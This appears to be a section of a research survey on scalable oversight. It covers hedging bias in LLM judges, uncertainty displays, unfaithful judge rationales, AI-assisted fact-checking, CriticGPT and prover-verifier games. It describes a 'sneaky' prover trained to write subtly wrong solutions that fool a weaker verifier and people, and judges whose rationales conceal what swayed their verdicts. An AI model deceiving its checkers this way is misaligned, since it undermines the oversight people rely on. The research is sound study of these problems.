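Four of the five judges accepted answers less often when they were hedged, whether the answers were right or wrong. Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4-turbo changed slightly in the opposite direction. The size of the effect also depends on the answers. On a second set, written by Microsoft's New Bing, hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers only from 88.9% to 82.3%. Phrases of certainty usually lowered acceptance too, but by less, so most judges accepted plain statements most often.

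The higher catch rates look like a benefit, but they mean that a model gains nothing by hedging when it is wrong. Suppose a hedge costs a model a reward of *a* when its answer is right and earns it *b* when the answer is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, hedging pays on average only if

(1 − p) × b > p × a

When both *a* and *b* are positive, the model does best by hedging whenever p is below b/(a + b), which is what a user would want. With GPT-4o as the judge, *a* is 19 points of acceptance and *b* is −6.5, so the model never gains by hedging, no matter how doubtful the answer is. A judge that ignored hedges would remove the penalty but still give the model no reason to hedge.

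Hedges had a larger effect when judges compared two answers that could both be right or both be wrong. When only one answer was right and only that one had a hedge, Llama-3-70B still chose it 72.0% of the time, down from 88.5%. In a separate test, where one, both or neither of the answers could be right, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% once GPT-4o's answers contained hedges.

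Nine people also did the judges' task on a sample of 100 answers. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. People can evidently ignore a hedge when they have a reference answer. Users don't have one, so it would be a mistake for them to ignore a calibrated hedge.

The bias also affects how competent a writer seems. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama 70B rated confident and hedged interview answers with identical technical content. It described 5 of 11 confident answers as showing exceptional competency or deep understanding, but described none of the hedged answers as showing clear understanding.

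EMBER's judges are old, but newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the state of the art, by replacing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model that can judge a question should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. In the inequality above, this ranking makes *a* and *b* positive. All five models instead scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one also dropped by an average of 22.6%.

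Fein and colleagues could partly correct this without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction v (scaled to length 1) that represents hedging. Before the model calculates a reward from its activation h, they remove the part that lies along v:

corrected h = h − (v · h)v

After the correction, the reward models tended to score direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not. This is much closer to the ideal ranking, but it rewards hedging on questions that are hard for the reward model, which may not be the ones the model in training gets wrong.

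### Where the penalty may come from

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had already tested one of those five reward models in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that broke off before naming a city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Accuracy can't explain the difference, since no reply contained an answer, but such fragments are unusual input for a reward model.

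The penalty for hedging was much milder in the human preference data used to train the model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. This doesn't prove that people disliked the hedges themselves, since hedged responses may have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the confident ones.

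They also found that base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while versions trained on human feedback did the reverse. This would be expected if training removes hedges, but these models were trained on human preferences rather than an LLM judge's.

Anagnostidis and Bulian told judges how confident another model was in the answer it recommended, and concluded that disclosing confidence can significantly improve judges' performance. However, they plot how sure one judge, Mixtral, was of the recommended answer. This partly followed the declared confidence, though they describe the effect as small. Following declared confidence will make a judge more accurate only if that confidence is higher for right answers.

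### What people do with expressed uncertainty

People treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult trivia questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or confident, and to look it up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. A judge that favors plain statements therefore favors wording that people read as certain.

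In a longer game, other participants saw complete answers, half of them wrong, and learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on the model. When right answers were always worded confidently and wrong ones were always hedged, people correctly chose whether to rely on the model 97% of the time. This condition is much stronger than calibration, because the wording identifies every error. For another group, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds were worded confidently. Their accuracy was 76% in the first 20 rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though the wording was reliable again. When the model instead hedged on five right answers, accuracy recovered from 66% to 98%. Confident errors seem to reduce people's accuracy for longer than unnecessary hedges do, although each group had only 25 people.

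The phrasing of a hedge matters too. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without responses from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. According to a later summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), these hedges reduced reliance when the model was wrong, and impersonal wording was less effective.

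Villavicencio and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 192 people without medical jobs answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. Half of its answers were wrong. The text of each answer was the same for everyone, but participants saw one of four displays:

- no uncertainty information
- one percentage for the whole answer (output level)
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage (relation level)
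- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability (token level)

Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web. The d' and c below are calculated from the published rates.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Catch rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 52.8% | 0.99 | −0.42 |
| Output level | 76.8% | 43.7% | 0.57 | −0.45 |
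| Relation level | 81.6% | 49.4% | 0.89 | −0.46 |
| Token level | 88.1% | 41.7% | 0.97 | −0.69 |

Token-level shading significantly increased agreement with the AI. People accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and d' hardly changed, as with the plausible explanations in JUPE. Perhaps they found the unshaded words reassuring. d' was lowest with the output-level percentage, but this may be chance, since accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. After adjusting for differences between people and questions, the estimated catch rates were also closer together, at 48% with no display and 43% with token-level shading.

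The relation-level diagram reduced outside checking. Link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 and searches from 0.34 to 0.25. These are probably averages per question, although the paper treats them as shares of questions, because one of its intervals for clicks runs above 100%. Less checking did not clearly lower the catch rate, perhaps because people aimed their remaining checks better. With the diagram, they searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, while people with no display showed no significant difference. Checking may also not have helped much on such hard questions. One participant reported carefully verifying answers by web search and still got half of them wrong.

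None of the displays was calibrated, because the researchers deliberately used the kind of uncertainty estimates that current systems produce, which are often overconfident. Better estimates might have helped more, but word probabilities measure how predictable each word was, not whether the statement was true. A model may therefore split probability between two synonyms while assigning near certainty to a false date.

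### The cost of rejecting good advice

A similar kind of shading made people more cautious in Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT and two photographs of jars of beans to count. People answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged, another saw it with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", and a third saw it with improbable words in red or pink. The third group's advice argued for an answer without stating it.

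The table covers only the LSAT cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The d' and c values are again calculated from the published rates, and are not comparable with those for all answers.

| Advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
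| Unstated answer | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Highlighting helped people reject 18 more of every 100 pieces of bad advice, but they also followed 14 fewer of every 100 pieces of good advice. Only the gain is statistically significant, but if both changes are real, highlighting mostly made people less willing to follow advice, whether good or bad. It would then increase correct decisions about advice only if less than about 56% of the advice that people disagreed with was good. The share would probably be higher than 56% when the model is much stronger than its user.

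The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed (p = 0.04), and it did so only on the LSAT questions. It was the same for good and bad advice, so it gave no information about which was which, but it may have prompted people to read more carefully. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see all the time.

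On the bean-counting task, nothing significantly improved that ratio. Highlighting made people less likely to adopt a good estimate in full (30% instead of 47%). When people had to work out the recommended number themselves, they were less likely to move toward it at all, whether it was good or bad.

People's own confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after correct ones. Participants who saw highlighting gave the advice significantly lower ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and how confident it made them, even though they rejected more of the bad advice.

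## Judge rationales shown to human raters

A developer can show a judge's rationale to a person checking the same output. If the rationale accurately describes how the judge decided, it may reveal a bad reason for the verdict. Even if the description is inaccurate, it may point to something in the output that the person can check. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that earlier work had tested judges' explanations for qualities such as coherence and consistency, but not for whether they accurately described how the judge reached its verdict.

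### Influences that rationales leave out

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. The prompt also included an invented label for each text, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. The researchers then swapped only the labels and asked again.

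Below are some of the more telling cases. The verdict shift is how much swapping the labels changed how often the judge picked the first text, in percentage points.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Verdict shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
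| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

At least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts on factual answers changed with the dates, and none of its rationales mentioned a date. Across all judges and labels, the average shift was about 18 points for factual answers, where 10% of rationales mentioned the label, and 23 points for stories, where 2% did. A mention also isn't reliable evidence of influence, since Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, which had almost no effect on its choices.

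The count of mentions includes rationales for verdicts that stayed the same, so Qwen's 57% may cover all of its changed verdicts or miss many of them. Some labels are somewhat relevant, since a factual answer from 1950 could well be out of date. But a reader who sees only praise for an answer's clarity cannot tell that the date affected the verdict.

In most of the tests in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), five small open judges compared two summaries that the same model had written to say the same thing in different words. This removed differences in quality as far as possible. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarization program.

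They report that the judges' explanations changed a great deal with the labels, even when the verdict did not. The differences scored 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical. By the published formula, 0.75 would mean that the software measured the two explanations as nearly opposite in meaning, which is unlikely for two comparisons of the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Any change to a prompt is also likely to cause some rewording.

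Their proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge commit to its evidence before it can state a preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them.
2. The notes are locked, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes.
3. The scores determine the verdict, and the justification has to refer to the notes.

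To test the remedy, Tapwal and colleagues first showed judges swapped labels and then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges using the remedy. Ties could explain part of this gap. Without labels, direct judges almost never called the summaries equal, while judges using the remedy did so 82% to 94% of the time, and a judge with no preference has less to revise. But judges that only reasoned through the same four criteria also called 71% to 84% of pairs ties and still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts after the reveal, so locking the evidence seems to matter. The researchers give no confidence intervals, though, and they did not test whether people find the locked notes useful.

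### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A rationale can make a true and useful point about an answer even if it leaves out what led the judge to its verdict. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, examined this with ReaLMistake, a set of 900 model responses in which experts had marked the errors. They asked 12 models to find the errors and checked the explanations of five by hand, 20 for each dataset. The three open models often gave wrong reasons for right verdicts and also reported errors in correct responses. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave better explanations but still made mistakes, especially about math problems.

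Those two models also missed most errors. When checking responses by an earlier GPT-4, the newer GPT-4 caught 60% of errors in the math task but only 12% and 13% in the two factual tasks. Human experts caught between 82% and 96%. When a response in the factual tasks contained an error, a person relying on GPT-4 would therefore usually have read an argument for accepting the response.

Newer judges do much better, but their results vary. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error. Seven judges chose the answer they judged better and explained why. For each correct verdict, a separate model checked whether the rationale identified the error or another relevant difference. On 245 items that at least one judge had got wrong, 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales passed, compared with 44.4% of Gemini 2.5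 Flash's. So more than half of Flash's correct verdicts on these items came with a rationale that would not have led a reader to the problem. Some of those verdicts may have been lucky guesses, since there were only two options.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had people read 390 rationales by 12 judges, without seeing the question or the answers, and say which answer each rationale favored. When the judge's verdict disagreed with a human annotator's, readers identified the judge's choice 87% of the time and the annotator's only 2% of the time, so the rationales for wrong verdicts almost never revealed the mistake.

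This is a less serious problem than it sounds, because a rationale can hardly favor two different verdicts at once. The readers also had no answers to compare the rationales with, so the test shows that the rationales were coherent but doesn't show that they would have misled someone checking the answers.

Writing a rationale also did not reliably improve the judges' own verdicts. It lowered their agreement with people by 1.5 points on average, and by 4.6 points for truthfulness, when they wrote it before the verdict and assessed each criterion in a separate prompt. It raised agreement by 1.4 points when they assessed all the criteria together, but the gain came largely from the three weakest judges, which produced more usable verdicts. Since these rationales also came before the verdict, that order alone is unlikely to explain the results of Proof-Before-Preference.

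### Fact-checkers with an AI assistant

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) directly tested whether a judge's output helps people check the same text. The task was to decide whether single sentences from Gemini's answers to users were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labeled 1,918 of these sentences.

The assistant was itself a judge that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict, using the size of the majority as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But it was right only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, which are the ones a developer would most want people to check. People did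 better than the assistant on those sentences.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then rated low-confidence sentences. One group had no help. The others saw one of nine versions of the assistant's output:

- search results alone
- search results and the selected quotes
- search results, quotes and written reasoning, in four versions with or without verdicts and a confidence score
- the overall verdict alone
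- the overall verdict with a confidence score
- two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts

The table shows how often raters were correct when the assistant's verdict was right and when it was wrong, including raters who hadn't seen the verdict. The 45% is calculated from the other figures. The d' and c values are also calculated, counting a rater's agreement with the assistant's verdict as acceptance.

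| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

When raters saw the reasoning and verdicts, they agreed with the assistant much more often, whether it was right or wrong. Most of the change was in response bias (c), as with JUPE's judges. With only the search results and quotes, raters were more accurate when the assistant was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Most of that change was in sensitivity (d').

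Both groups had the same quotes, so having the evidence did not keep raters from being misled once they could also read the assistant's conclusion. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues added an explanation to sources, people caught fewer errors.

A rater can follow a verdict without reading anything else, which works well only when the verdict is right. A rater who has only quotes must compare them with the sentence and draw a conclusion. That rater may avoid the assistant's reasoning mistakes, and the quotes may be sound even when the assistant's verdict is wrong. But some raters will fail to reach a conclusion that the assistant got right. This is probably why, on sentences the assistant judged correctly, raters scored only 79% with the quotes, compared with 86% with the full reasoning.

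Showing raters only search results made no clear difference, whether the assistant was right or wrong, and neither did showing them the two opposed outputs. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both. But the raters shown only search results spent the longest on each sentence, so perhaps they read the results and couldn't find the relevant parts, which selected quotes would have shown them.

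It is less clear which part of the fuller output misled people. Raters did significantly worse on the assistant's mistakes when they saw its verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence, but not when they saw the verdict alone or the reasoning without a verdict. This is weak evidence that only combinations are harmful, because at least one of the nonsignificant effects (a regression coefficient of −0.343) was almost as large as the effect of the verdict with confidence (−0.356).

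Higher pay didn't solve the problem. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on sentences the assistant had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did far worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. This is hard to reconcile with Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account, unless the assistant's reasoning made raters so confident that checking seemed pointless even with the bonus.

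The benefit of quotes is also uncertain. It rests on the only one of nine comparisons with the unaided group that reached significance for overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and one such result could easily arise by chance. In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1% and the quotes no longer made a clear difference. The full output with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The evidence that the full output harms accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that quotes improve it.

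The best version also depends on how often the assistant is right. At the rates in the table, showing reasoning and verdicts would give higher overall accuracy than showing quotes alone if the assistant were right more than about 74% of the time. A developer who tested both versions on ordinary sentences could easily choose reasoning and verdicts, even though they do more harm on doubtful sentences.

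### Critiques that point to a flaw

OpenAI had earlier asked models to look for faults instead of giving a verdict. Its *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code. Its model, CriticGPT, quotes part of a program and comments on what is wrong with it. For the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code, partly by whether the critiques caught the bug. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

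CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model told to write a critique both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But both models reported nonexistent and trivial problems much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT.

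Reviews by contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments were more complete than reviews by contractors who worked alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of contractors who worked alone. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own.

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and also invents more. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and choosing among them with the formula

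score = reward model's score + length setting × number of quoted passages

A higher length setting favors critiques that flag more passages. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would best help people who rate answers for training.

Every program in the main comparisons had a known fault, so the results can't show how often a critique makes people reject a program that works. Measuring that would require correct programs as well as buggy ones.

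In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", and people took a second look whenever it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters substantially lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because CriticGPT had already picked out suspicious answers. It is also unknown how many of the lower ratings were correct. Still, people dismissed the reported problem or thought it minor in about three quarters of cases, so they were not simply accepting CriticGPT's critiques.

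A comment on a quoted line gives a reader much less to check than an argument that a whole program works. If the comment correctly identifies a bug, that alone shows the program is faulty. If the comment is wrong, a reader who knows the language has a good chance of seeing that the line does what it should. With an argument for a verdict, the reader has to check every step or trust the conclusion. Such an argument mainly makes the reader more confident that checking is unnecessary.

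The DeepMind quotes worked in much the same way, and a program guaranteed that they came word for word from the search results. A quote could still be irrelevant or come from a bad source, but a rater could judge that by reading a few sentences.

This advantage shrinks when the reader lacks the knowledge to assess the claim, as some of OpenAI's contractors did with unfamiliar Python libraries. It also shrinks when the flaw is an omission, because there is no faulty line to quote. Automated judges also struggle with omissions. On the hard items in Li and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%, but it chose correctly only 59.2% of the time when the worse answer had left out an important qualification.

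## Solutions trained to be checkable by a small verifier

CriticGPT looks for faults in text that another model has already written. In a second project from 2024, OpenAI instead trained the model that writes the text, so that a much weaker model could check it. The model wrote worked solutions to grade-school math problems with numerical answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) then tested whether people could check the solutions too. They call such solutions legible if people accept the right ones and aren't fooled by similar-looking wrong ones.

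### How the game works

The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The proof system is complete if the prover can always produce a correct solution that the verifier accepts, which in this report's terms is a hit rate of 100%. It is sound if no prover, even a deceptive one, can make the verifier accept a wrong solution, which is a catch rate of 100%.

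In OpenAI's version, the prover and the verifier are both language models from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The researchers gave each model half of the training problems and repeated two steps over several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is right. Training raises its score for right solutions relative to wrong solutions to the same problem. In the first round, the solutions come from the starting prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
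2. The prover learns to write solutions in one of two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. The helpful role rewards right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role rewards wrong solutions that convince it.

Both models then go back to their starting weights, so only the verifier's training data changes from round to round. The next verifier's training data includes solutions that fooled the previous one, labeled as wrong.

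A program marks a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one. The verifier scores solutions without access to the known answer, but its training and the prover's reward both depend on that answer.

The difference between two scores expresses how sure the verifier is about which solution is right:

P(solution 1 is the right one) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

A gap of 2 points, for example, means 88%. For the prover's reward, let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The rule that worked best was:

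- V′ if the score is above average and the solution fits the role
- −V′ if the score is above average and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if the score is average or below

The table applies this rule to some invented scores. The last column shows a reward for convincingness alone, which the researchers also tried.

| Solution | V′ | Helpful role | Sneaky role | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
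| Right | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

A prover in the helpful role gets its lowest reward for a very convincing wrong solution. If the reward depended only on how convincing a solution was, that solution would earn the same reward as an equally convincing correct one.

A right solution can still earn less than a wrong one under this rule, since a right solution with a below-average score earns −1, less than a wrong one that is slightly more convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule after comparing it with one that gave the verifier's score to any solution that fit its role and −2 to all others. Under that alternative, the two roles soon developed different styles, and a very small model could easily tell which role had produced a solution. The researchers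 suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of checking the math. Under the rule they chose, the small model could also tell the roles apart in the first round, but by the last round it did little better than chance.

They also prove that an idealized game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then makes its best reply, has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. If some wrong solution still convinced the verifier, the sneaky prover would switch to it, and the verifier would no longer be doing as well as it could. Real language models may never reach such an outcome, and people are not ideal verifiers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check. We therefore can't infer from the theory whether people can also check the solutions that a small verifier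 can.

### The test on people

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain that this can happen because the reward depends only on the final answer, so the wording before it can drift any distance from ordinary language without lowering the reward. They trained three small models on similar problems and had other models try to guess the answer from part of the reasoning. For two of the three, the answer was harder to guess after training for correctness than after training on worked examples.

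In the human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the starting model, from the correctness-only model at two stages of training, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. The wrong solutions were these models' own mistakes, and none came from the sneaky prover. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments, or more than 200 per person.

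According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people were slower to check solutions from the model trained only for correctness and made nearly twice as many errors as with less optimized solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where users most need to notice mistakes.

From round to round, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and needed less time. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, so the rise made up for an earlier drop, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. Training against the verifier prevented the loss that came with training for correctness alone, but it did not clearly make solutions easier to check than the starting model's.

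The published results give overall accuracy, not separate rates for right and wrong solutions, so d' and c can't be calculated. Even so, a change in c, people's general readiness to accept solutions, is unlikely to explain the correctness-only result. If their errors rose from 10% to 20% while d' stayed the same, c would have to move by about 1 from a neutral starting point, more than twice the average shift that plausible explanations caused in JUPE's judges. People probably got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The improvement over the helpful prover's rounds may have been smaller, and a change in c could explain more of it.

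It is less certain that people missed more of the correctness-only model's mistakes. The instructions told them to judge the whole solution, but their judgments were apparently scored only on whether the final answer was correct, so anyone who rejected an unintelligible solution with a correct answer would have been marked wrong. In the contractors' sample task, for example, a solution reaches the correct total weight for a group of animals after asserting that "the pink frog is a green toad". Accuracy may therefore have fallen partly because people sensibly rejected bad arguments for correct answers.

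The choice of problems may have worked against the more accurate models. A problem could be used only if the model had solved it in some of 128 attempts and failed in others, which ruled out about a third of the problems in each round. A better model fails mostly on harder problems, and its solutions to those may be harder to check no matter how clearly it writes.

Given a few minutes, most adults could solve these problems themselves and would have little need for the explanation. The 45-second limit makes checking hard enough for the wording to matter, much as it would for a harder problem. But readers who are short of time differ from readers who lack the knowledge to check, such as those in Palod and colleagues' exam study.

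### Wrong solutions that convinced the verifier

The sneaky prover's early solutions exploited weaknesses in the verifier that no person would share. In one problem, the task was to work out how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after 60% were sold. The solution contained a description of lemonade as a sweet drink and speculation about the seller's relatives but no calculation, yet the verifier gave it a high score.

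Later wrong solutions could be much more subtle. In one, about sharing the cost of paint, the only mistake was calculating 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the two roommates bought four gallons instead of three and paid $100 each instead of $75. Not every late solution was this subtle, and another relied on November having 11 days. When GPT-4 rated the solutions piece by piece, the average piece of a wrong solution improved during training while the worst piece stayed very bad, which suggests that the flaws had become more local.

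The verifier meanwhile became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to deceive it, using three different rewards, and these provers generally needed more training steps to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of them succeeded within 8,000 steps in any round after the first. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute, the size used for the human results, remained exploitable until the fourth round.

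The sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge over the rounds, and the share they labeled correctly fell from a fairly high starting level. If the result is real, training the prover to deceive a model also made it better at deceiving people.

The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Over about a month, ten contractors judged solutions from the early rounds first and the later rounds afterwards, with a minute per solution. If they grew tired or careless, their accuracy would have fallen even if the solutions had not changed. But if they improved with practice, the true effect is larger than the one observed. The main test avoided this problem by showing the rounds in random order, but it left out the sneaky solutions.

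The same pilot provides the only human data on training for convincingness alone. In this variant, the prover had no roles and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. The researchers call this variant "iterative Goodharting", after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were right. The researchers then added right and wrong solutions from the whole round to the verifier's training data.

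The verifiers generally took longer to exploit in later rounds, and some of the medium-sized ones were eventually not exploited at all in the full 8,000 steps. But people's accuracy did not change significantly over the three rounds tested. A verifier can evidently become more robust without measurably helping readers, although a test with ten contractors could easily have missed a modest benefit. Each new verifier in this variant also learned which of the convincing solutions had been wrong, a safeguard that is missing when training against a fixed LLM judge without known answers.

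People may have benefited in the main experiment because the helpful role penalized convincing mistakes. The reward rules make this plausible, but no experiment compared the two methods with the same contractors and time limit.

The verifier's size also affected the game. Training followed much the same course when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth. When asked the age of a girl's father, one prover repeated phrases about defining "useful concepts" and answered 385 instead of 45.

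Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover: the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not grow more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause. The result is discouraging for developers whose judge is about as large as the model it trains, because a stronger evaluator did not automatically make the text more legible.

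### The accuracy cost of legibility

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved half as much over the starting model as the correctness-only model did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, read the published chart as showing about 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model.

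The loss of accuracy can cancel out the benefit of legibility for someone who cares only about undetected errors. At 80% accuracy, a model gives 20 wrong answers in 100, and a more legible model at 60% gives 40. If readers miss 30% of the first model's errors and 15% of the second's (invented rates, chosen so that one is double the other), they miss six errors from each. The more legible model would still help readers who can send rejected answers to an expert, because they would catch 34 of its errors and only 14 of the other model's, though they would also have more errors to send.

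Part of the loss probably arises because the model works out the answer in the same text that the verifier has to follow, so any method the verifier can't follow lowers the reward, even if it works. Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the tax may be too pessimistic for this reason. Sharing weights between the two roles may also have hurt, since the helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible. A comparison at equal accuracy would show how much legibility the game itself added.

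Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on how far a model drifts from human language also limits the reward it can reach. Their measure of drift covers final answers as well as reasoning, so a model that wrote perfectly clear English would count as having drifted if it answered better than people do. The proof therefore doesn't show that making reasoning legible must reduce performance. The theorem also doesn't determine how large the loss would be in practice, and their experiments did not test it.

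Among recent models, the trade-off between accuracy and legibility looks weak. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two much weaker models the opening parts of reasoning traces from 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. But when the 12 models are ranked on their overall results, the correlation is only about −0.17. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate models, wrote the most useful traces.

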